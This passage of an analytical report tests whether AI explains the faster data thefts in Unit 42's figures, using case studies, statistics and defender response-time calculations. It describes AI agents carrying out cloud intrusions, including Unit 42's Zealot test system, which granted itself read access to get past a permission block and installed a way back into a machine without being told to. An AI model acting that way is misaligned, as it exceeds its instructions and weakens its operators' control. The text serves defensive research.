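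**Finding out what is on the victim's systems** suits a language model well. The work involves running commands, reading pages of output and deciding what to try next, and a model can read that output in seconds. In an attack on a US hospitality and gaming company, an AI agent listed 20 of the company's Amazon cloud services across eight regions.

The victim may also have an AI assistant that knows its systems. Unit 42 warns that an intruder with a stolen account could ask it for network maps and administrators' instructions. The insider in Unit 42's annual report used the company's assistant in much the same way, which is good evidence that AI can help with this step. But Unit 42 doesn't mention a data theft in that case, and if the insider stole nothing, the case can't have contributed to a faster time to exfiltration. Even if there was a theft, there may be no initial compromise to time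 it from, because an insider has legitimate access from the start.

Gaining privileges sometimes takes no time, because the intruder's account may already have them. Unit 42 examined more than 680,000 identities in cloud accounts and found that 99% of the users, roles and services had excessive permissions. When an intruder does need more access, much of the work is trial and error, which an agent can do quickly and persistently. AI's help with code did save time in one of the November campaigns, where an agent tried five methods in a row and compiled attack code on the victim's machine after ready-made versions failed.

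Agents also do work that a thief could skip. One agent used stolen credentials to move from a Linux server to a Windows server, began planting web shells within two minutes, and had put them in more than 40 places 26 minutes later. Having so many ways back in makes an intruder harder to remove, but copying a database doesn't require that many. If the agent planted them before taking any data, it slowed the theft.

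Finding valuable data can be tedious for people, especially when the documents are in a language they don't read. The agent at the hospitality company saw the names of the company's storage areas and went straight for payment and financial data. AI may save a lot of time at this step, but the published cases don't include a separate time for it.

Connection speed limits how fast data can be copied, with or without AI. At 500 megabits per second, 100 gigabytes take about 27 minutes. AI can help by picking out the most valuable tenth, which would take less than three minutes to copy. But if the measured time ends at the first file, the amount of data stolen doesn't affect it.

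Attackers could also use AI to be stealthier instead of faster. In its May 2025 post on agentic attacks, Palo Alto Networks predicted that agents would slow their traffic and send data out in small pieces to avoid attention. It gave the example of malware that waits until the user opens Outlook. Both tactics would lengthen the time to exfiltration, so a more capable attacker could look slower by this measure.

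### After the data are out

Two of the clearest uses of AI in Unit 42's annual report concern extortion, which begins after the timed part of the attack has ended. In one case, Unit 42's negotiators noticed that the criminals' replies were unusually uniform in tone, grammar, rhythm and response time. Unit 42 calls this consistent with templates or AI. Criminals have long used templates, so the replies are weak evidence that these criminals used AI. If they did, it probably helped mainly by letting the same people negotiate with more victims at once.

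In the other case, the drunk extortionist used a language model only after stealing the data, so the model can't have sped up the theft.

It isn't clear that AI has made extortion more profitable either. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks wrote that attackers were using generative AI to negotiate higher ransoms. Yet victims who negotiated that year reduced the ransom demand by a median of 61%, compared with 53% in 2024. The median payment rose from $267,500 to $500,000 but fell from 0.6% to 0.26% of the victim's estimated revenue. A shift toward larger clients could explain much of this pattern, whether or not attackers used AI to negotiate.

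### Unit 42's laboratory tests

Unit 42 has tried to measure what AI can do by attacking its own systems. Its first published figure came from a 2025 ransomware simulation that took 25 minutes. Palo Alto Networks called this "a 100x increase in speed, powered entirely by AI". The median time for real thefts was two days, or 2,880 minutes, which is about 115 times as long.

That number is large mostly because of the baseline chosen. The simulation was about 11 times as fast as the 2024 first quartile of 285 minutes. 19% of real thefts that year took less than an hour. The simulation was at most 2.4 times as fast as those, and some of them may have been faster than the simulation.

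The two-day median also includes nights, time spent on other victims and hours when the intruder did nothing, whereas a test team has one target and a reason to finish. To isolate the effect of AI, Unit 42 would have needed a second team attacking the same network without it. The post doesn't mention one, and it doesn't describe the network, the models or the number of attempts. The test shows that a 25-minute attack is possible in a laboratory, but not how much of the speed came from AI. Most of the post's stage-by-stage account of agentic attacks is a forecast, and Unit 42 concedes that AI still amplifies traditional techniques without fundamentally changing them.

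Unit 42 described its next test in much more detail. Zealot, which it presented in April 2026, is a group of AI agents for attacking cloud systems. A supervising agent holds all the information about the attack, decides what to do next and directs three specialists, one each for networks, web applications and cloud accounts. Each specialist receives only its current instruction and reports what it finds. Unit 42 chose this design because agents without central control had repeated or obstructed each other's work.

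The target was an isolated environment on Google's cloud platform that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. They placed Zealot on a machine inside it and told it to get sensitive data out of BigQuery, Google's service for large databases, without suggesting how. Zealot scanned the network, found a web application on a connected network, and used a flaw in the application to get an access token. With the token, it listed the databases and chose one labelled "production". When its first attempt to read the data failed for lack of permission, Zealot exported the data to a new storage area and gave itself the right to read from there.

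This took two to three minutes from initial access to exfiltration, according to daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack*. Zealot started inside the environment, so "initial access" probably means the break-in at the web application. If so, the time excludes the earlier scanning.

The order of events is better evidence of Zealot's ability than how long the attack took. Given a single instruction, it found a way around an obstacle, and in another instance it installed a way back into a machine without being told to. But the researchers had made sure that a route to the data existed, and Unit 42 doesn't mention defenders trying to stop the attack. People also had to step in several times because the agents were stuck in a loop. For example, the network specialist agent often spent a long time examining an address that a person could see was irrelevant. In a real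 company with thousands of addresses, such detours could easily take longer than the two or three minutes of the successful attack.

### An intrusion in under ten hours

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2 September 2026) describes a real ransom attack on a company network in which AI agents did most of the hands-on work. The agents used more than 50 techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue in less than 10 hours. Unit 42 estimates that an attack on this scale would have taken people around two weeks.

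The attacker got in through a publicly reachable interface, and an AI agent mapped the internal services. Other agents searched the company's source code for passwords and tokens. Some of the tokens opened the system where the company stored its most important credentials, including those of its top-level administrators. The attacker then misused the company's software development tools to steal the keys to its cloud services, and used them to run more AI work on the company's account and at its expense. An attempt to plant backdoors in the code that configures the cloud systems failed because the company had restricted who could change that code.

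The evidence that the attacker used AI is strong. The attacker told Unit 42's negotiators about it, and investigators found scripts they were highly confident a model had written, as well as structured notes that agents had passed to one another. At the attacker's request, an agent also left behind an 80-page audit of the company's security weaknesses.

The estimate of two weeks is less certain. The attack was at least 34 times as fast as people if they would work around the clock for two weeks (336 hours), but at least eight times as fast if they would work ten eight-hour days. Some of the gain may therefore come from agents running overnight. Unit 42 compares the impact to a coordinated effort by several red teams but doesn't give their size, so the total working hours could be much higher.

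Ten hours is still more than eight times as long as 72 minutes, but the two figures describe very different amounts of work. A large job can take longer than a small one even when AI makes it many times faster. An intruder with a stolen token for a customer database may be able to start downloading within minutes and finish within the hour, using only two or three techniques and no AI. The September attacker took over much of a company's infrastructure and set up several independent ways to keep access.

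The 10 hours also cover the whole operation, whereas Unit 42 usually measures only the time up to the theft. The cloud keys left the network before the attacker started using them, and other data may have left earlier. Unit 42 doesn't say when the first confirmed exfiltration happened, and it could have been well before the 10 hours were up. Even at the full 10 hours, the case would be in the faster half of the thefts in Unit 42's data, where the median is two days.

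News Anyway's *AI-Powered Script Kiddies Now Match State-Sponsored Hackers, Unit 42 Warns* (2026) repeats the comparison between 10 hours and two weeks as a finding about AI in general. The numbers match the September case so closely that they probably come from it and aren't a second result.

The same article reports that Unit 42's staff used AI to do the equivalent of one to two years of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) in three weeks, which is roughly 17 to 35 times the usual rate. Individual tests weren't necessarily that much faster, because a team can run many agents on many systems at once. Criminals who did the same could steal from more victims in a month without reducing the time to exfiltration for any of them.

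### How much of the time AI would have to speed up

Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat intelligence, has said that attackers use AI to streamline certain stages of an attack. If AI speeds up only some stages, the time spent on the others limits how much faster the whole attack can be. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

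Take a theft that lasts 285 minutes, and suppose that AI makes a share p of that time s times as fast. The new duration is

285 × (1 − p + p/s) minutes.

This equals 72 minutes when p = 0.747 / (1 − 1/s). The table lists p for several values of s.

| Speed-up of the steps where AI helps (s) | Share of the original time those steps must take up (p) |
|---|---|
| 2 times | Impossible |
| 4 times | Over 99% |
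| 5 times | 93% |
| 10 times | 83% |
| 17 times | 79% |
| Unlimited | 75% |

To cut a data theft from 285 minutes to 72, AI, however fast, has to speed up steps that take at least 213 of the original minutes, about three quarters of the total. If copying the files still takes 27 minutes, for example, AI has to cut the other 258 minutes to 45, making that work nearly six times as fast.

An agent that carries out every step after the break-in could meet this condition. An attacker who only asks a chatbot for help with an occasional script probably couldn't, because reading, typing, deciding and waiting would still take much of the time. By the summer of 2026, some attackers had agents that did most of the hands-on work, but people still gave the agents goals. Help Net Security reported in September that Google's threat analysts had not yet seen criminals use a fully autonomous system against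 real targets. Each time an agent has to wait for a person, AI can speed up a smaller share of the total time.

The calculation treats 285 and 72 minutes as the duration of the same theft before and after AI, but they are the first quartiles of two different sets of thefts. The first quartile could also have fallen because a few slow thefts became very fast while the rest stayed as they were. AI would then have to affect fewer thefts but shorten each one more. To cut a theft from a day to an hour, AI has to speed up steps that took at least 96% of the original time.

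Attackers can also save time by skipping a step, which counts in the formula as an unlimited speed-up. A caller who uses an AI-generated voice to persuade a help desk to hand over the right account no longer has to look for privileges. But a thief who buys a working access token skips the same step without AI, and the measured time would be the same for both.

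## Whether AI caused the faster thefts

The argument that AI caused the change has three premises:

1. The fastest data thefts were faster in 2025 than in 2024.
2. Attackers used AI in the same period.
3. AI shortens some of the steps between initial access and data theft.

The three premises don't imply the conclusion that AI made the fastest thefts faster. All three could be true even if the attackers who used AI weren't the ones who committed the fast thefts, or if those who did used it only to write ransom notes. The argument also needs the premise that the attackers behind the additional fast thefts used AI for steps within the measured time and would have taken longer without it.

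This missing premise is the weakest. The fastest thefts probably got faster, although chance could account for part of the fall in Unit 42's figure. Several firms have also documented attackers using AI in 2025. The evidence that AI shortens the steps after a break-in is strong for the summer of 2026, when AI agents did much of the hands-on work, but weaker for the year the annual report covers. Nobody has published direct evidence that AI caused the fast thefts. Unit 42 describes several attackers who used AI that year but doesn't give a time to exfiltration for any of them. It reports how long the fastest quarter of thefts took, but not whether those attackers used AI. It also writes that evidence of large-scale AI adoption by state-backed groups "remains limited".

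The press release claims that attackers' use of AI made attacks four times as fast, which leaves little room for any other cause of the speedup. That claim needs much more evidence than the modest claim that AI helped some thieves work faster.

### The best case for AI

The share of thefts completed within 72 minutes rose by about 5.5 percentage points, from an estimated 19.5% in 2024 to 25% in 2025. AI could explain the whole increase if it brought only one theft in 18 below 72 minutes. If Unit 42 timed 300 thefts in 2025, that would be 16 or 17 of them, which a few criminal groups could have carried out.

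The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence against AI having sped up the thefts. An intruder can paste a command's output into a chatbot on another computer and type the chatbot's answer into the victim's system. The victim's logs will show only the typed commands, so investigators could have worked on many such thefts without recognising that AI was used.

The first quartile also fell faster in 2025 than before, which suggests a new cause. It fell from just under 15 hours in 2021 to 285 minutes in 2024, or by about a third per year on average. At that rate, it would have been about 194 minutes in 2025, but it was 72. However, the earlier trend is based on only two data points, and few thefts in 2024 took between one and five hours, so a few more fast ones could lower the quartile sharply.

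The annual report contains one example from the right period in which attackers used a model for the theft itself. LAMEHUG, the Russian malware that Ukraine's authorities reported in July 2025, used a model to generate the commands for gathering information about the system and copying documents into one folder. Unit 42 writes that this replaced a human operator with an automated workflow. LAMEHUG was probably faster than a person typing commands, but probably slower than ordinary malware that already contains the commands, because LAMEHUG had to wait for the model's response.

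The median stayed at about two days, which counts against a broad effect from AI. If most attackers had been using AI routinely and it had sped up most of their thefts, the median should have fallen. AI might have helped only the attackers who were already quick, or it might have saved time mainly before the break-in. Rounding could also hide a fall of several hours in the median.

Any cause other than AI that brought one theft in 18 below 72 minutes would also have been enough to explain the faster thefts, and Unit 42's own data contain several candidates.

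### Tokens that open the database directly

The best-documented alternative explanation is that what thieves have to do to reach the data has changed. The clearest example is the thefts in the summer of 2025 that used stolen Drift tokens. Companies had connected Drift, owned by the software firm Salesloft, to their Salesforce databases using OAuth, a standard that lets one application use another on a customer's behalf. The customer approves the connection once, and Salesforce then issues a token that Drift presents whenever it needs data.

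A valid token doesn't show Salesforce who is using it, so whoever stole Drift's tokens could retrieve a company's customer records with the permissions the company had granted Drift. The thief didn't have to deceive an employee, install malware, look for an administrator's password or move between machines. There was also little to search for, because the customer database is usually what is worth stealing.

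In the case Unit 42 investigated, the theft looked like routine traffic between the two applications. The investigators then found nearly 100 other applications connected to the victim's Salesforce account, each of which was another possible way in. Many were dormant or unmonitored, or belonged to people who had left the company. In the June talk, Palo Alto Networks cited Drift as an example of how one weak connection can affect hundreds of organisations.

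Unit 42 hasn't published how long the Drift thefts took, but a theft of this kind can easily be over within an hour. The measured time presumably starts when the thief first uses the token on the victim's data, and the first download can follow at once. The thieves may have used a model to write the script that requested the records, but they could have done so before the measured time began for the first victim, and writing such a script is routine work for a programmer. Unit 42 doesn't mention AI in its account of the case.

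Thefts like these may have become more common. Data from SaaS applications was relevant to 6% of Unit 42's cases in 2022, 12% in 2023, 18% in 2024 and 23% in 2025. Unit 42 hasn't reported how much faster such thefts are, so the table shows how much of the change in speed their growth could explain under several assumptions about that difference. The calculations assume that the SaaS share of timed thefts was the same as the SaaS share of all cases, and that each type of theft was as fast in 2025 as in 2024.

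| SaaS thefts done within 72 minutes (assumed) | Other thefts done within 72 minutes (implied) | Resulting rise in the overall share |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15% | 1.3 points |
| 60% | 11% | 2.5 points |
| 80% | 6% | 3.7 points |
| 100% | 2% | 4.9 points |

The rise to be explained is about 5.5 points. If 60% of SaaS thefts were that fast, the growth in their number would explain a little under half of it. The bottom row would explain nearly all of it but isn't realistic, because the 23% includes cases in which investigators only needed data from a SaaS application. But the SaaS share may have grown more among data thefts than among all cases, since these applications contain little except data.

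The SaaS share grew by about the same amount every year, which fits the long decline in theft times since 2021 better than it fits a sudden drop in 2025. But so few thefts in 2024 took between one and five hours that even steady growth could have pushed the quartile down sharply once the quartile reached that gap.

### Extortion without encryption

Extortionists also encrypted files less often. The share of extortion cases without encryption rose from 8% in 2024 to 22% in 2025, while the share with data theft stayed about the same (60% and 57%). Criminals who don't encrypt files usually threaten victims with stolen data instead. If all the cases without encryption involved theft, they made up 13% of extortion thefts in 2024 (8 out of 60) and 39% in 2025 (22 out of 57). The real shares are probably somewhat lower, because some criminals rely on harassment alone.

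Attackers normally steal data before encrypting it, so skipping encryption doesn't directly shorten the measured time, but it could do so indirectly. A ransomware group needs control of many machines to paralyse a company, and it may spend days getting that control before it risks discovery by taking data. A thief who only wants data can leave with the first valuable database. TechRadar's article credits AI with the faster attacks, but it also quotes Palo Alto Networks calling extortion by data theft alone "faster, quieter" for attackers, which is an explanation that doesn't involve AI.

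This explanation partly overlaps with the previous one, since a thief who takes customer records from Salesforce has no files to encrypt. The two effects therefore can't simply be added together.

### Clients, automation and rented ransomware

Unit 42's client base also shifted towards larger organisations with more mature security, which could have moved the figure in either direction. A large company has more systems to search, which slows an intruder down. But it probably also has more SaaS applications, keeps better logs and catches more of the slow intruders before they take anything, all of which would make the measured thefts faster.

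Intruders also entered the largest companies by different means. Software flaws accounted for 26% of initial access there and phishing for 17%, compared with 22% each across all cases. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a server may start closer to the data than one who tricks an employee into opening a file on a laptop. Without theft times for each company size, it is impossible to say which effect was larger.

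Ordinary automation can speed up every step without a language model. A script can try a stolen password on 500 machines or copy every folder with "finance" in its name, and attackers have used such scripts for decades. In ransomware as a service, developers rent out finished malware, often with a website for publishing stolen data and instructions for negotiating. Renting saves the attacker weeks of preparation. Most of that falls outside the measured time, but tested tools and a fixed procedure also help once the intruder is inside. Many intruders don't need special tools. Remote access tools, which IT departments use for support, made up 39% of the techniques that Unit 42 recorded attackers using to control compromised machines.

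In the executive summary of its 2025 edition, Unit 42 attributed the growing speed of intrusions to automation and "streamlined hacker toolkits". It listed AI there as a separate trend, and added generative AI to the causes only in the chapter on speed. In the 2026 edition, Unit 42 listed AI as the first trend and cited the faster thefts as evidence for it. Unit 42 hasn't published anything to show that automation mattered less in 2025 than in 2024.

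But automation and rented ransomware, like AI, were available in both years, so they can explain the change only if attackers used them more or better in 2025. Unit 42 has no figures on that for any of the three. The growth in SaaS cases and the decline in encryption were at least measured over the same two years.

### What was fast before AI

The median time to exfiltration fell from nine days in 2021 to two days in 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so attackers had no capable chatbot for most of that period. Something other than AI probably caused this fall, the largest on record, and it may still have been speeding up thefts in 2025.

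Even so, the company and the press have linked this earlier fall to AI. In a report on Unit 42's research into AI agents in 2025, SC Media wrote that attackers were using AI to steal data faster, and cited the drop from nine days to two between 2021 and 2024. But the median had already reached two days in 2023, and it didn't fall noticeably after that, even while attackers' access to AI improved.

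An intrusion by Muddled Libra, also known as Scattered Spider, shows how quickly people can work with the right account. According to the 2025 edition of Unit 42's report, the group deceived a service provider's help desk and gained access to a privileged access manager, a system that guards administrators' credentials. It used credentials stored there to take over an account with high privileges across the network. All this took 40 minutes. The group then broke into a password vault, added its own account to a client's cloud environment, and gave that account the permissions needed to steal data.

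The 40 minutes ended when the group gained the privileged account, before the theft, so they are not a time to exfiltration. But gaining privileges is often one of the slowest steps, and Unit 42 doesn't mention AI in this case. The group's later use of AI-generated voices may help it deceive more help desks, but a privileged account gives the same access whether or not the voice on the phone was real.

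### The 15-minute scans

In its annual report, Unit 42 also presents scans that begin within 15 minutes of a software flaw's announcement as a sign that AI is speeding up attacks. It credits the 15-minute figure to "Unit 42 research" without giving a date.

The same figure appears in Unit 42's account of its 2022 incident response report. Unit 42 took it from a 2021 report by the team behind Cortex Xpanse, a Palo Alto Networks product that tracks an organisation's systems on the internet. According to *Cortex Xpanse Researchers Identify Missing Metric for a Modern SOC* (Rachwald, 2021), the researchers monitored 50 million internet addresses belonging to 50 large companies from January to March 2021 and recorded how soon scans began after a flaw was announced. The monitoring ended more than a year and a half before ChatGPT was released.

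Some of the confusion about the date comes from Unit 42. Computing's *15 minutes*, an article on the 2022 report, quotes Unit 42 crediting the figure to a 2022 edition of the Xpanse report, but Unit 42's page now gives the year as 2021.

The figure has also come to sound more impressive with repetition. According to Rachwald, most of the scans began between 15 and 60 minutes after the announcement, so 15 minutes was the fast end of the range. The Xpanse report was already less careful, stating that scans began within 15 minutes, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Exchange Server Attackers Launched Scans Within Five Minutes of Disclosure*. The five minutes in the headline refer to scans for one set of flaws in Microsoft's email server, which began even sooner.

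None of this required AI. As Rachwald points out, a scanner could already contact every public address in IPv4, the older and more common internet address system, in less than 45 minutes. Attackers only had to add a test for the new flaw and run the scanner.

Unit 42 may have repeated the measurement since then and found the same 15 minutes. In that case, scanning is no faster than it was five years ago, and the figure is weak evidence that AI has sped up attacks. AI may well have shortened the next step, which is to turn the announcement of a flaw into a working attack. But both steps come before initial access, so doing them faster could not have lowered the time to exfiltration.

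### What Unit 42's analysts said later in 2026

After the report came out, a Palo Alto Networks intern interviewed two senior Unit 42 analysts about the report's chapter on AI. In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, Andy Piazza says that attackers are applying AI to methods they already use, and that Unit 42 has seen no meaningful shift in their capabilities. He thinks media coverage makes AI-enabled campaigns look more common than they are. He says that so far they are "nascent and have not had major impacts", though he expects this to change as more attackers adopt AI.

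Richard Emerson, who manages a threat intelligence team, agrees that AI hasn't created new ways to attack but puts more weight on its growing use. He describes a ransomware attack in which an AI agent, with some human involvement, worked on every stage and shortened the timeline. He also mentions criminals who steal access to companies' AI accounts and run up large bills.

The interview doesn't contradict the claim about speed, because a tool can make an attacker much faster without giving him new abilities. In the intern's summary, AI is changing the speed and scale of attacks more than the attacks themselves. But Piazza's remark about major impacts is hard to reconcile with the press release, because if AI had made the fastest quarter of data thefts four times as fast, that would surely be a major impact.

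Piazza was still sceptical in the summer. In IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, he discusses the Chinese-speaking attacker whose AI agent exposed its own files. The attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets, with little success. "Most of the AI attacks we're seeing are not very successful," Piazza said.

On 26 August, less than a month after Unit 42 published its research on that campaign, its leaders took a very different tone. *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Sam Rubin told a briefing that AI was a "generational shift in cybersecurity" and that organisations were poorly equipped to detect and answer attacks at machine speed. Sherrod DeGrippo, Unit 42's vice president of threat intelligence, said that AI had "seeped into every part of what threat actors do". She added that fully agentic attacks were not far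 off, but that attackers were using AI "piece by piece" for now.

### Whether the evidence or the emphasis changed

In April, Palo Alto Networks joined Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave large technology companies access to its Mythos model to find and fix software flaws. Unit 42 estimated then that attackers would have the same capabilities within a year. By August, it was investigating the intrusion in which AI agents did most of the hands-on work in under ten hours, which Rubin described as one of the "early waves" of the threat. This case was much more serious than Unit 42's main example a month earlier, an agent that kept failing.

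Between 15 October and 12 November, Unit 42 published further evidence in three studies of attackers who used AI. One covered an open-source agent framework that attackers had used against semiconductor and defence organisations. On 24 November, Dekel and Fakterman described more than ten campaigns.

The speakers also differed in emphasis, partly because they were answering different questions. Piazza described the attacks Unit 42 had seen, most of which were still unimpressive. Rubin also discussed what the newest models could do in Unit 42's own tests, and what would happen once attackers had them. In the same month as the briefing, Unit 42 concluded in its malware study that most AI-enabled malware was still test code and research. Palo Alto Networks had been selling a service called Frontier AI Defense since April. According to News Anyway, Rubin and DeGrippo gave similar warnings at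 a later briefing, where the service's early findings were presented.

The details of the ten-hour case also changed between accounts. At the briefing, Rubin estimated that the attack would have taken at least ten days without AI. A week later, Unit 42 put it at around two weeks, which may be the same estimate if Rubin meant working days. Kapko writes that the attacker exploited 50 applications and other weaknesses, whereas Unit 42 counts more than 50 techniques. Unit 42's article first called the intrusion a ransomware attack, and the company corrected this the next day, according to Cornelißen's *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* (2026), which compares the first version with the current one. An outside analyst quoted in eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* considers it a human-directed intrusion in which AI carried out delegated work.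 These changes don't make the case less serious, but they are a reason to wait a few days before repeating the first figures from a briefing.

The annual report's cases, on which the 72-minute figure is based, end in September 2025, but nearly everything that alarmed Unit 42's leaders came from 2026. Their warnings therefore can't support the claim that AI caused the faster thefts of 2025, and if anything they weaken it. In the June talk, Palo Alto Networks described a destructive but conventional intrusion and asked the audience to imagine how much faster it would be "when frontier AI is in the hands of the adversary". If the large gain in speed was still ahead in June 2026, AI probably contributed less to the speed of thefts in 2025 than the press release claimed.

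In October, News Anyway still presented the older claim that AI had made attacks four times as fast as a finding of the annual report. It did so alongside the new case, so a reader could easily take the ten-hour intrusion as confirmation of a figure from a year earlier.

### What data would settle the question

Unit 42 could help test whether AI caused the faster thefts, even without knowing which attackers used it, by publishing the first quartile of theft times in 2024 and 2025 separately for SaaS applications and for all other targets. If each type of theft took as long as before and only the share of each type changed, AI is a poor explanation. If thefts from ordinary company networks also became much faster, the Drift case and others like it can't fully explain the change. The same comparison would work for extortion with and without encryption, and for large and small clients.

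Times for each step would help to distinguish the causes further. Logs often record when an intruder first logged in, gained higher privileges, opened the first valuable database and sent out the first file. Stolen tokens let an intruder skip whole steps. An AI agent mostly takes the same steps with shorter pauses between them, and copying a given amount of data takes as long as before. If theft times fell mainly because the pauses were shorter, that would point to agents or other automation, whereas missing steps would point to better access.

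To measure AI's contribution directly, investigators would have to mark each case for AI use and record how sure they are. This is feasible, since CrowdStrike already counts intrusions involving AI agents. The Russian-language article *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026), published in mid-November, reports that the company had recorded three times as many in the second half of 2026 so far as in the first half. Some of the increase may come from analysts getting better at recognising agents. CrowdStrike also found some of the agent systems only because the attackers had left their files in open folders, so its count probably misses more careful groups.

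Investigators would have to identify AI by something other than speed. If analysts label intrusions as AI-driven because they were fast, they will find that AI-driven intrusions are fast. Faisal calls speed the first thing that gave the agents away in the campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman studied, but the agents also left better signs. They put section headers in their commands in every campaign, and in more than half they wrote notes in their scripts explaining their reasoning.

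Hidden AI use would cause the opposite error, understating the effect of AI. Some attackers who used AI without leaving traces would end up in the comparison group, making the two groups look more alike than they are.

The comparison would also need to cover similar intrusions, with the same entry method, similar initial privileges, the same type of data and clients of similar size. Otherwise, faster thefts might only show that groups using AI prefer easy targets, or that skilled groups adopted AI first. Comparing the same group before and after it started using AI would remove some of these differences, though groups also get better with practice.

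Such a study would need many cases. Suppose that 25% of thefts without AI and 40% of similar thefts with AI finish within 72 minutes. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of thefts needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.60) / (0.40 − 0.25)² ≈ 149.

That is about 300 timed thefts in total, half of them with known AI use. Unit 42 is unlikely to have had close to 150 data thefts with confirmed AI use in 2025, so several firms would probably have to pool their data and agree on when to start and stop timing a theft.

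## How fast a defender has to respond

A security team stops a data theft only if containment, meaning cutting off the intruder's access, comes before exfiltration. The team's response has four parts, and their sum has to be shorter than the theft:

detection + triage + decision + containment < time to exfiltration

| Part | Starts when | Ends when | Common cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The intruder gets in | A tool or a person raises an alert | Nobody collects the relevant logs |
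| Triage | The alert appears | An analyst concludes that it is a real intrusion | The alert waits in a queue |
| Decision | The analyst asks to act | Someone with authority agrees | Nobody knows who may shut a system down |
| Containment | The team starts to act | The intruder has lost all access | The team overlooks a second account or token |

Unit 42's responders saw several of these delays. Palo Alto Networks says that in many cases the evidence was already in the logs during the attack, but the victim's team had to piece it together from unconnected tools. Unit 42 also blames slow containment on unclear ownership and manual checks. It doesn't publish how many minutes each delay added.

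Few teams seem to track the total time from the start of an attack to containment. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, surveyed 444 security staff for the training company SANS and found that the most common measure, which 70% reported, was the number of incidents handled. Among other measures, he recommends tracking the time from detection to containment. That would be more useful, but it leaves out the time before detection, which may be the longest part. Sophos (2025) found a median of 73 hours from the start of an attack to exfiltration, and a median of another 2.7 hours before anyone detected the attack. So in at least half of those cases the alert came after the theft, and responding to it faster could not have prevented the theft.

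### What a given response time achieves

A team that always contains intruders within a certain time stops the thefts that would have taken longer. Defenders can therefore use Unit 42's figures to estimate what share of thefts they would stop at a given response time.

| Containment, counted from the intruder's entry | Thefts stopped, 2024 | Thefts stopped, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hour | 81% | 78% |
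| Within 72 minutes | 75–81% | 75% |
| Within 285 minutes | 75% | 50–75% |
| Within 2 days | About 50% | About 50% |

The ranges reflect gaps in Unit 42's published figures. The share of incidents in which a team that needed an hour could respond before data was stolen fell by three percentage points between 2024 and 2025. For a team that needed 285 minutes, the drop may be almost nothing or as much as 25 points. The 72-minute figure therefore matters most to teams that take between one and five hours, while the two-day median matters more to a team that takes a week.

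The curve applies to a team only if the thefts it faces resemble Unit 42's cases, which are successful thefts from organisations that then called for outside help. A company that keeps its customer data in SaaS applications may face more fast thefts than a manufacturer that keeps its designs on internal servers. Attackers may also have become faster since 2025. If every theft now took half as long, a team would have to finish responding within 36 minutes to stop 75% of them.

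It also assumes that the team always takes the same time to respond. If the team needed one hour in half of all cases and two days in the other half, it would stop about 64% of thefts (the average of 78% and 50%), although its average response time would be about a day. In practice, the slow responses may also coincide with the fast thefts, since a thief who logs in with a valid token and goes straight to the database gives the team little to notice.

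Finally, the curve counts containment as complete. If the team resets a password but leaves the intruder's session open, the theft continues.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a company's analysts work through alerts in the order they arrive, and an intruder logs in with a stolen password on a Tuesday morning. The table gives the response in minutes, before and after two changes.

| Step | At present | With an urgent queue | With an urgent queue and advance approval |
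|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Triage: waiting for an analyst | 180 | 10 | 10 |
| Triage: investigation | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Decision | 90 | 90 | 5 |
| Containment | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 325 | 155 | 70 |

The slowest step is the wait for an analyst. If the team puts unusual administrator logins and large downloads in an urgent queue, it saves 170 minutes without buying anything. This could raise the share of thefts stopped by anywhere from 0 to 25 percentage points, because the total response times before and after this change both fall in the unpublished part of the curve. The next-slowest step is the decision. If managers agree in advance which accounts an analyst may disable, the total drops to 70 minutes, which is fast enough to stop about 75% of thefts.

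Buying faster tools for the other steps would save much less time. Software that cuts containment from 15 minutes to one saves 14 minutes out of 325. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey of 250 security staff, reports that 72% of teams already using AI had cut the time they spend investigating alerts by at least a quarter. Kohgadai's employer, Prophet Security, sells such AI. Even if the figure is right, cutting this team's investigation time by a quarter would save only five minutes.

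Nights and weekends can matter more than all of this. If nobody looks at alerts outside a 40-hour week, an alert arriving at a random time waits about 15 hours on average. One arriving at 17:00 on a Friday waits 64 hours, longer than the median theft takes. Such a company should arrange cover outside office hours, from its own staff or a monitoring service, before it tries to save minutes elsewhere.

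A team can fill in the "at present" column from recent incidents and exercises, as long as it still has the logs. Sophos found that cases with logs missing due to short retention had doubled in a year, mostly because of firewalls that kept logs for seven days by default, and in some cases for only 24 hours. Without them, a team can measure how quickly it reacted to the alert but not how long the intruder had already been inside.

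### Preventing the fastest thefts

After both changes, the example team would still be too late for about a quarter of thefts, some of which may take only minutes. Automatic containment can catch a few of these if the team gets a very early alert, but for most of them prevention is more realistic. Sophos (2026) similarly concludes that, for attacks in general, prevention still gets better results than detection and takes less effort.

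Unit 42 found that preventable gaps "materially enabled" more than 90% of breaches. It sorts the gaps into limited visibility, inconsistently applied controls and excessive trust in identities. In several investigations, for example, the victim had fully deployed endpoint protection in one business unit, but it was missing or degraded in another. Each measure below closes a gap of this kind.

| Measure | Effect on a fast theft | Gap it closes |
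|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | A fake login page can't capture anything the thief can reuse | Weak or inconsistently applied login controls |
| Short-lived tokens | A stolen token soon stops working | Trust that continues long after login |
| Fewer standing permissions | A stolen account opens less data | Excessive trust |
| Limits on bulk export | The thief gets less data per hour | Weak control over how data move |
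| Inventory of connected applications | The team can remove unused ways in | Limited visibility |

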